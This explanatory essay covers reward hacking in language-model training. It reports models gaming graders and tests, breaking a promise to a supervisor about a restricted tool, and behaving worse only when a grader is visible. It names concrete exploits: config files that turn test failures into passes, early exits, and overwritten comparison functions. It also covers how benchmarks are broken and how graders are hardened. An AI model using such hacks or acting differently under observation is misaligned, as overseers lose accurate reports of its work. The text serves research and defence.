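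Each reward gives a policy little information about its evaluator, but the policy can learn about it in other ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. They studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In tests designed to bring out attention to graders, the checkpoints opened the grading script or ran searches aimed at the grader in up to a third of samples. The paper also cites an evaluation by the AI evaluation group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. A human intruder would also use early submissions for reconnaissance, but the training rule can't, because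 it acts only on what the policy has already written.

Boredom or fear of arrest can stop a human attacker but not a training run. A human can also plan a campaign across many targets, whereas a trained policy, once the developer freezes its weights, starts each task afresh unless someone gives it a memory. The weights retain what the policy learned about exploits, but how far that carries over to new exploits depends on the model. A person who has found one exploit usually knows to look for others. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that their Qwen models were slow to learn hacking through reinforcement learning because these models tend not to carry it over from one coding problem to the next.

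### A defender who trains the attacker

Unlike a defender facing a human attacker, a developer controls how the policy is trained. The developer chooses its data, prompts and reward, can examine its weights, and can return to an earlier checkpoint if training goes wrong.

Inoculation prompting, which several groups described in 2025, uses this control. During training, the developer adds text to the prompt that permits or even requests hacking, then leaves it out when people use the model. In an experiment that Anthropic summarises, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of hacked test cases, paired with prompts that requested the hacks, and the model did not learn to hack. A likely explanation is that each update teaches a response to a particular prompt, so training on requested hacks mainly strengthens compliance with such requests and has little effect on what the model does when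 nobody asks.

Permission can also change what else a model learns from hacking. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, models that learned to hack began to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that telling the model that hacking was acceptable almost eliminated the blatant misbehaviour, and that Anthropic already uses the technique to train Claude. Similarly, a penetration tester doesn't become a burglar by breaking into a client's network with permission.

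The permission does not repair the evaluator, which still rewards the hack. Højmark and colleagues add that inoculation only partly solves the wider problem and can still lead a model to generalise in undesirable ways.

Forbidding hacks also has limits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on hard programming problems with a faulty grader. The system prompt described three ways to fool the grader, and its five versions ranged from requesting hacks to forbidding them. All four models learned to hack. Their pass rates on the faulty grader rose, while the share of programs that passed a strict grader stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. By the logic of inoculation, they could also do harm, because rewarding a forbidden hack reinforces disregard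 for instructions.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has suggested that developers choose the attacker's motive. Because flawed rewards may produce some bad motive whatever developers do, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes steering the model towards benign reward-seeking traits. If reward hacking then affects the model's wider motives, it should strengthen those traits. Redwood's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving such a model what it wants, and withholding it if developers notice dangerous behaviour.

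Either plan depends on guessing the policy's motive correctly, because an incentive that satisfies one motive may not satisfy another. A classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motives are about as plausible and carry different risks.

### Does the policy attack at all?

The argument for treating a policy's output as adversarial input depends only on the optimizer selecting for high scores, not on the policy intending anything. Feldt's evolved braking software, for example, earned its perfect score without any concept of a simulator.

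Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the common inference that because training selects for reward, the trained system wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that policy-gradient training, the kind used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), will not generally produce such an agent.

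Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button at the time, the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about buttons. Later the robot may learn that the button exists and what it does. By then thousands of updates have favoured tidying, and if the robot pressed the button, it would only be training itself towards something other than tidying. Turner therefore expects it to leave the button alone.

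He gives two answers to the objection that training selects for high reward. First, selection for something doesn't guarantee a desire for it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Second, training that selects for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching goals.

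The second answer is weaker when the evaluator is faulty, because it relies on reward and task success going together. If a grader accepts a program that exits early, the policy can earn reward without solving the problem. Selection then favours passing the grader over solving the problem, even if it doesn't favour a desire for reward as such. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with the selection argument and gives developers no reason to trust a weak grader.

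Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. In 2022 he assumed that an agent early in training would not yet know about reward, so training could not reinforce thoughts about it. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he accepts that language models understand the concept before reinforcement learning begins, so he is less sceptical that training could strengthen a motive to seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary training alone will not turn a model into a reward optimizer. He argues that almost all observed reward hacking consists of unintended solutions, such as hardcoded test answers. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

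Readers of that post replied that models such as o3 optimize for reward in the weaker sense that they try new tricks to "solve the task", which they may take to include tampering with test code. One reader asked how to classify an agent that overwrites a timer. Another answered that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so faking it is not the same as overwriting the reward. By that reasoning, the replaced clock in KernelBench is an exploit in Dullien's sense but not evidence that the policy is a reward optimizer.

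According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern objected to Turner's argument on the grounds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to policy gradients without a learned model of the environment. RLVR normally falls within that limit, so his argument still covers reward programs.

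The best reply to the selection argument is that the word "attack" implies too much. A human attacker who fools one grader will probably try to fool the next, but selection can produce a narrow habit that works on one grader and fails on every other. Calling that habit an attack might lead a developer to prepare for an intelligent opponent that isn't there. This objection is fair, but it concerns how policies behave outside training. During training, the optimizer keeps searching for weaknesses in the grader even if the policy itself isn't looking for them.

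Turner also argues that nobody should build an agent whose main aim is a high verdict from a grader, because such an agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. An agent that cares about an outcome, such as making diamonds, would avoid plans that trick its own judgement, because being tricked would leave it with fewer diamonds. He concludes that designers who aim an agent at verdicts must make the grader withstand every plan the agent could think of, and that a different aim would remove this requirement.

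Critics have replied that any capable planner has to compare many plans and may come across one that misleads it, as people do when they reason their way into a delusion. Turner's advice also concerns what the finished agent aims at, and RLVR needs a grader during training whatever that aim is. A developer who agrees with him still has to write a grader that doesn't reward hacks, or the training may produce the aim he warns against. His warning applies more directly to a system that draws hundreds of responses and submits the highest-scoring one, because the system as a whole optimizes the grader's verdict even if no model in it aims to.

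### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A narrow habit and a goal can produce the same hack. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of a paper by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model that always adds a skip marker to difficult tests without reasoning about reward. It defines reward-seeking as the tendency to adjust behaviour to what the model believes its grader rewards, so reward-seeking and hacking can each occur without the other. To tell a habit from reward-seeking, one can change that belief and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

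The researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if a false claim were true. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer for-loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

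If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the model follows users instead, the gap is negative.

In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and switched to them. Describing opposing preferences for two parties solved this problem. On short Python tasks, the method then correctly identified whether each of three models had been trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership.

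They then applied it to the o3 checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one.

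The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Only the claim that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much, as one would expect if the model already acted as though graders reward finished tasks. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The upward trend also varied between evaluations, and the checkpoints had received no safety training.

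This evidence shows that reinforcement learning can make a policy attend to its grader. The selection argument doesn't require that, and Turner's essay gave little reason to expect it. But the evidence doesn't show a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. The model that broke its promise finished the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. One transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, comes closer. A user asks for a random odd number, stray metadata shows a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model returns 4.

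Training on hacks can increase this sensitivity. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack showed an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a hacking version of Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a related effect inside Claude Fable 5, which represented more hackable environments differently from less hackable ones. This difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so at least part of what it had learned depended on representing a grader.

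### Misbehaviour that depends on a visible grader

In an August 2026 study described by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training environments they could find, to see where a hacking habit spreads. The model hacked and cheated on benchmarks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to drop such refusals by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

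Earlier work, including Anthropic's 2025 study, found wider effects. For example, Owain Evans and co-authors reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the newer model may have treated hacking as part of being tested, and so did not see itself as a villain.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, proposes more generally that reflexes that take no reasoning, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, but long, goal-directed plans do not. He bases this on his everyday use of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which never tried to deceive him the way models do in benchmarks. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, divides the cases by type of grader. As Astral Codex Ten understands him, an automated grader can be hacked, while a grader with a loose rubric can only be flattered,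 and models correctly treat people as more like the second kind.

A human attacker normally has the same motive from one target to the next. The model in Qi and colleagues' study behaved more like a student who cheats only in exams. It may want a grader's approval, or graded settings may trigger habits it learned there. Anyone writing a reward program faces the same problem in both cases, because every training run contains a grader. Either kind of policy may also behave well wherever it expects a monitor to reward good conduct, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than it seems.

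### Hacks that pass between agents

Human attackers sell and publish exploits. Hacks can also spread between policies without anyone deciding to share them. After their experiment with prompts, Hu and colleagues trained the same four models again without mentioning hacks in the prompt. They first gave the models synthetic documents about how the testing software works, and all four learned to hack.

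The researchers then used two of the trained models as sources of example programs. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly hacked by adding a configuration file that made the test software report failures as passes, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly ended the tests early. The researchers showed up to ten passing programs from one source to other models that had not received this training, and asked them to write code for a new task. They counted a program as a hack only if it used a known trick, passed the faulty grader and failed a strict one.

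Given ten programs from the Qwen model as references, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted hacks 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than 1% for GPT-5.5. When models could retry after seeing why their first attempts had failed, GPT-5.5 produced a hack on about 25% of the tasks it had failed at first. The researchers think the configuration file spread more easily than the early exit because it looks like ordinary test infrastructure. A model could copy such a file without meaning to cheat, so imitation can also produce hacks without an attacker's intent.

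The researchers also derive when a rare hack spreads. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it, and a small fraction x of these are hacks. The chance that one of the k is a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent hacks after seeing exactly one hacked program, and u the chance that it writes a passing program after seeing none. About kxθ of its attempts are then passing hacks, out of roughly u passing programs in all, so each step multiplies the hacked fraction by

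R = kθ / u.

Like the reproduction number of an infection, R must exceed 1 for a hack to spread. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, R is 1.25 for an agent that succeeds at 40% of tasks, so the hack spreads. For an agent that succeeds at 80%, R is about 0.63, and honest programs crowd the hack out. This explains why hacks persisted mainly on hard tasks.

In some chains, as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents copied from one another on hard tasks, comments justifying the early exit became more frequent and more persuasive. In the feedback setting, programs from the sixth step of such a chain led Qwen3-235B to hack on 65–83% of the tasks it had first failed, compared with 9–16% for programs from the original Gemma source. No developer set out to reward persuasion, but the comments plausibly became more persuasive because each agent copied hacks more readily if they came with a good excuse.

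These results show that a developer has limited control over the attacker. A developer can choose the training, prompt and data of one policy, but that policy may learn hacks from another company's agent through shared code. Hacks can also spread through plans. When the hacking Qwen model wrote only a plan, every model the researchers tested as a coder produced some hacks from it.

Coders that reviewed their own submissions delivered fewer hacks, and separate reviewing agents cut the rate to zero or nearly zero in several cases. But even the reviewers that missed almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions.

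## Attacking evaluators before training, and what hardening achieves

Software companies often hire people to attack a product before its release, fix the flaws they find, and have them try again. If a policy's output is like an attacker's input, the same practice should improve reward programs. Several research groups tried it in 2026.

The work divides into three roles, usually filled by language models. An attacker looks for a response that earns reward without doing the task. A fixer changes the evaluator to reject that response. A validator then checks that honest solutions still pass, since a grader that rejected everything would block every exploit but be useless. Ray's fuzzer, which mutated templates, was a simple attacker, but a language model can also read the task and plan.

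### What attackers found

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a coding agent that attacks whole benchmarks. It finds where the evaluator handles anything the agent under test controls, scans those places for eight known kinds of flaw, and builds an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

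BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a task, and only AgentBench stayed below 90%. The Berkeley team behind BenchJack had attacked eight benchmarks in the spring. Their score on OSWorld, a set of desktop-computing tasks, rose from 73% in that attack (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*) to above 90% in the later paper.

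Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack reported affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python projects, has a flaw that affects every task. Its grader restores the original test files before running them but leaves in place any other files the agent created, including the kind of configuration file that the hacking Qwen model used to turn failures into passes.

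### A pass depends on the attacker

An exploit that works on every task reveals little about the individual tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects. The attacking model saw the bug description, the tests it had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which the prompt told it not to reproduce. It proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan counted a passing patch as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one of 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model.

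Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). Given the same prompt, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%, and for 35 different tasks across the three runs. An audit with the weaker model would have passed 38 tasks, and the stronger model found exploits for at least 24 of those. When an attack fails, the evaluator has therefore been shown to be secure only against attackers of that strength, with that much information and that many attempts.

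The excerpt from the reference fix made a large difference. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 broke 32.0% of the tasks. This condition is closer to training, where the policy doesn't see the reference.

The rates also depend on what counts as wrong, since a valid alternative fix can differ from the reference on an input the bug report doesn't mention. Counting only differences on inputs the report describes lowers the two rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The first version of the paper gave 28.6% for the weaker model because it included three tasks where the only passing patches were the real fix. An attacker told to cheat can solve the task by accident, and 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches matched the reference when it was not given the excerpt.

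Some graders that accept wrong outputs still survive a determined attack. Rajan had an agent attack the graders of 61 scientific tasks for up to an hour each, and it beat none of them. He then corrupted the reference outputs of 40 such tasks by scaling them, adding noise or deleting values, and ran 780 corrupted outputs through the real graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only each table's number of rows and its minimum value, so a table whose other results were missing earned full reward. The agent had attacked four of those five graders and failed.

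### Repairing in a loop

Zhong and colleagues first surveyed 1,968 command-line tasks. Three frontier models, told to cheat but unable to see the graders, hacked 323 of the tasks (16%). The researchers then built a loop that repairs graders automatically.

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without solving the task. If all three fail, the loop stops and treats the grader as robust against that hacker.
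2. The fixer receives the record of a successful hack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. It can also mark the attempt as a legitimate solution and change nothing.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited grader. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. The hacker can read the grader's source code, which a policy in training normally can't. Fixers working on tasks that use the same grading code share their repairs.

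Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer, and stronger models then attacked the hardened evaluators. On KernelBench, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 0%, and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave it exploits written by people, its rate fell from 50% to 39%. KernelBench was probably easier to harden because all its tasks share one grader, so attacks on 100 tasks helped improve a single program.

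In one variant, the hacker couldn't read the source and the fixers didn't share repairs. The loop ended after two rounds because the hacker found no new exploits. The repairs lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate to 20%, but Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at 61%.

The follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), adds a step before the loop that puts the agent and the grader in separate sandboxes and lets only listed output files pass between them. Each repair must then meet three conditions: a reviewer must find no changes that weaken the grader or alter the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver must succeed without hints. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna had hardened.

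| Share of attempts that earned reward | Original | After separation | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without the grader's source | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Hardening cost about $1.45 per task in model fees. Most of the benefit came early. Attacks made without access to the source succeeded 18.3% of the time after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% after fifteen. Repeated search still did better than a single repair. When the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and made one validated repair, 24.5% of attacks without that access succeeded, as did 83.3% of attacks with it.

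Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks before hardening without seeing the source. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are weak evidence, because an exploit that turns up in 1% of attempts has a 97% chance of not appearing in three. A training run that samples each problem 57 times, the average in the coding runs described earlier, would have about a 44% chance of finding the same exploit. This assumes the policy tries the exploit as often as a model told to cheat, and most policies probably try it less.

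### Dullien's objection to narrow defences

Software security has long used defences that make exploits harder without removing the underlying bug, and Dullien observes that attackers have regularly found ways around them. He compares blocking one way of attacking a bug to banning one idiom in a programming language, because the attacker is programming a weird machine and can usually write the same program another way. Finding the new idiom takes effort, but the attacker only has to find it once and can reuse it against the same target.

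He prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and quickly stop the program, however the attacker exploits those states. His example is a strong stack cookie, a value stored beside a function's return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the cookie, so the program checks the cookie before the function returns and halts if it has changed.

Patching discovered hacks can repeat the mistake he describes. After Wang and colleagues patched their benchmarks once, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The others left the underlying design unchanged, for example by still running the agent and evaluator in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching reduced the share to under 10%, and to zero on two of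 them. Claude Code both attacked and patched the benchmarks, so those figures don't show how well the patches would resist a stronger attacker.

Manual repair has limits too. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then broke 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. One of the model's patches was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but was a table of the 16 queries the tests used.

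In one task that Zeng and colleagues hardened, the hacker replaced a library's comparison function with one that did nothing, so the fixer wrote its own. The hacker then found the new function through the program's call stack and overwrote it, and the fixer moved the comparison into the body of the test. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or exited early. The fixer responded by checking correctness independently and requiring every test to run. Opus 5, given the source, then failed in all three attempts to hack the task, but succeeded in all three against a version repaired only once.

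Separating the sandboxes works more like the defences Dullien favours, because it removes the agent's access to the grader whatever attack the agent planned. Hinted attacks still succeeded 82.0% of the time after 15 rounds of patching alone, compared with 5.2% when the researchers also separated the sandboxes. Separation did little against attackers who could read the source, since they could still craft outputs that the grader would wrongly accept.

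His objection has less force against repairs to the grader's requirements. A KernelBench task required a fast kernel for computing averages. The hacker's kernel returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during timing, so the fixer checked the timed results too. Every timed call used the same input, so the hacker then computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time. The fixer gave each call a fresh input, and the next three attacks failed. That repair enforces the task's implicit requirement that the kernel do the work on every call. It defeats any method of reusing answers from earlier calls, whereas a scan for the hacker's particular code would have blocked only that way of writing it.

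Repairing the grader doesn't help when it can't observe whether the task succeeded, as with the customer's refund. Zhong and colleagues found such a case in a task that asks for a file to be overwritten several times before it is deleted. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Why a training run may be easier to defend

The usual reply to Dullien's objection is that a training run is a bounded attacker, because the developer decides how many responses the policy can submit and what it can see. If a hack appears, the developer can stop the run, repair the grader, and resume from a checkpoint saved before the hack spread. A company can't undo a leak of its customers' passwords in this way. A patch that would delay a human attacker by only a month may therefore last until training ends.

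Zhong and colleagues add that a hacker from the same generation of models as the policy is unlikely to miss what the policy would find, since both learned from similar data. They didn't test this in a training run, and Rajan's results suggest caution. Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same tasks three times with the same prompt and broke 35 of them in total, but each run missed at least six of those 35. A policy also changes as it trains, so attacking the grader before training is less informative about later checkpoints. Developers could repeat the attack during training, using each new checkpoint as the hacker and telling it explicitly to cheat. Zeng and colleagues leave using their loop during training to future work.

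Rolling back also requires noticing the hack. Moya and colleagues proved that it can't be detected from the training record alone, so someone has to check responses against the real task.

### The cost of strict checking

Every fix to an evaluator risks making it reject correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the first version of the hacker-fixer loop reduced the pass rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, agents had to repair a statistical model. To stop them from faking a success flag, the fixer added a test that compared the model's gradients with those of a reference solution. The test also rejected honest repairs that added regularisation, a standard technique that changes the gradients. Maths graders can be too strict in simpler ways. For example, Ray's strict verifier was arguably too strict about its final-answer marker.

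The KernelBench experiment had a more serious problem. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues validated repairs by running one reference solution instead of a solver. The reference didn't use the PyTorch function that the task instructions recommend for loading custom GPU code, so it kept passing when the fixers blocked that function along with the exploits. By the eighth round, the grader rejected every honest solution in the researchers' test set. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of the rules, honest passes returned to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and attacks still failed. The 0% attack rates reported above therefore describe a grader that needed further correction after the loop.

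A policy trained against the uncorrected grader would have learned to avoid the function its instructions recommended.

Validation makes hardened evaluators reject fewer honest solutions, but they still reject some. In the follow-up study, removing all three checks cut the honest pass rate from 91.2% to 71.2%, while the success rate of attacks without the source fell from 12.1% to 7.5%. Testing a repair on stored solutions doesn't always reveal this problem. One repaired image-classification task accepted all 11 stored solutions, then rejected a new solver's program that needed a file the repaired rules blocked. The fixer allowed the file and kept its other defences.

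Models are unreliable at writing and judging such repairs. Rajan asked a model for tests that would block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Another model judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In the run that didn't check tests against the reference, the judge reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. Running each new test on both the reference and the exploit takes little compute and catches these errors, but it doesn't show that other correct solutions will pass. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks in which at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

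### Auditing rewarded answers

An attack before training shows what an evaluator would accept. Rajan instead examined what one had already accepted, in 5,016 recorded attempts that other researchers had used to train a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. Each attempt was in the data because it had passed its tests, so the tests had acted as the reward. He compared 873 of the patches with the reference fixes by running both, leaving out patches whose text matched the reference. In 19.4% of cases, the patch and the reference fix behaved differently on an input that the bug report described.

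Many of those differences were harmless, such as a different ordering of results. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed them, both models judged 6.4% wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. One wrong patch detected the tests' random-number seeds and returned answers from a table. A similar audit of a newer set of recorded attempts, published by Nvidia, judged 9 of 384 rewarded patches (2.3%) wrong and cost $2.51. No person labelled any of these cases, so the rates depend on the models' judgement.

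The two kinds of check can give different impressions of the same benchmark. On DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan's audit confirmed only 12 as wrong. He notes that a separate audit, TestJack, which used different models and a different rule for confirming errors, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. An audit's reliability depends on its standard of correctness, and a developer who wants to compare rates over time has to keep that standard fixed.

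An audit's sample size determines how rare a hack it can catch. By the same calculation as for repeated wrong tries, a 95% chance of sampling at least one accepted error requires 149 rewarded responses if 2% are hacked, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Checking about 150 rewarded responses at regular intervals would therefore usually catch a hack while it was still uncommon, provided that the auditor recognised it, but would probably miss one that the policy had only just found. The audit results should stay out of the reward, because otherwise the policy would be trained against the auditor as well.
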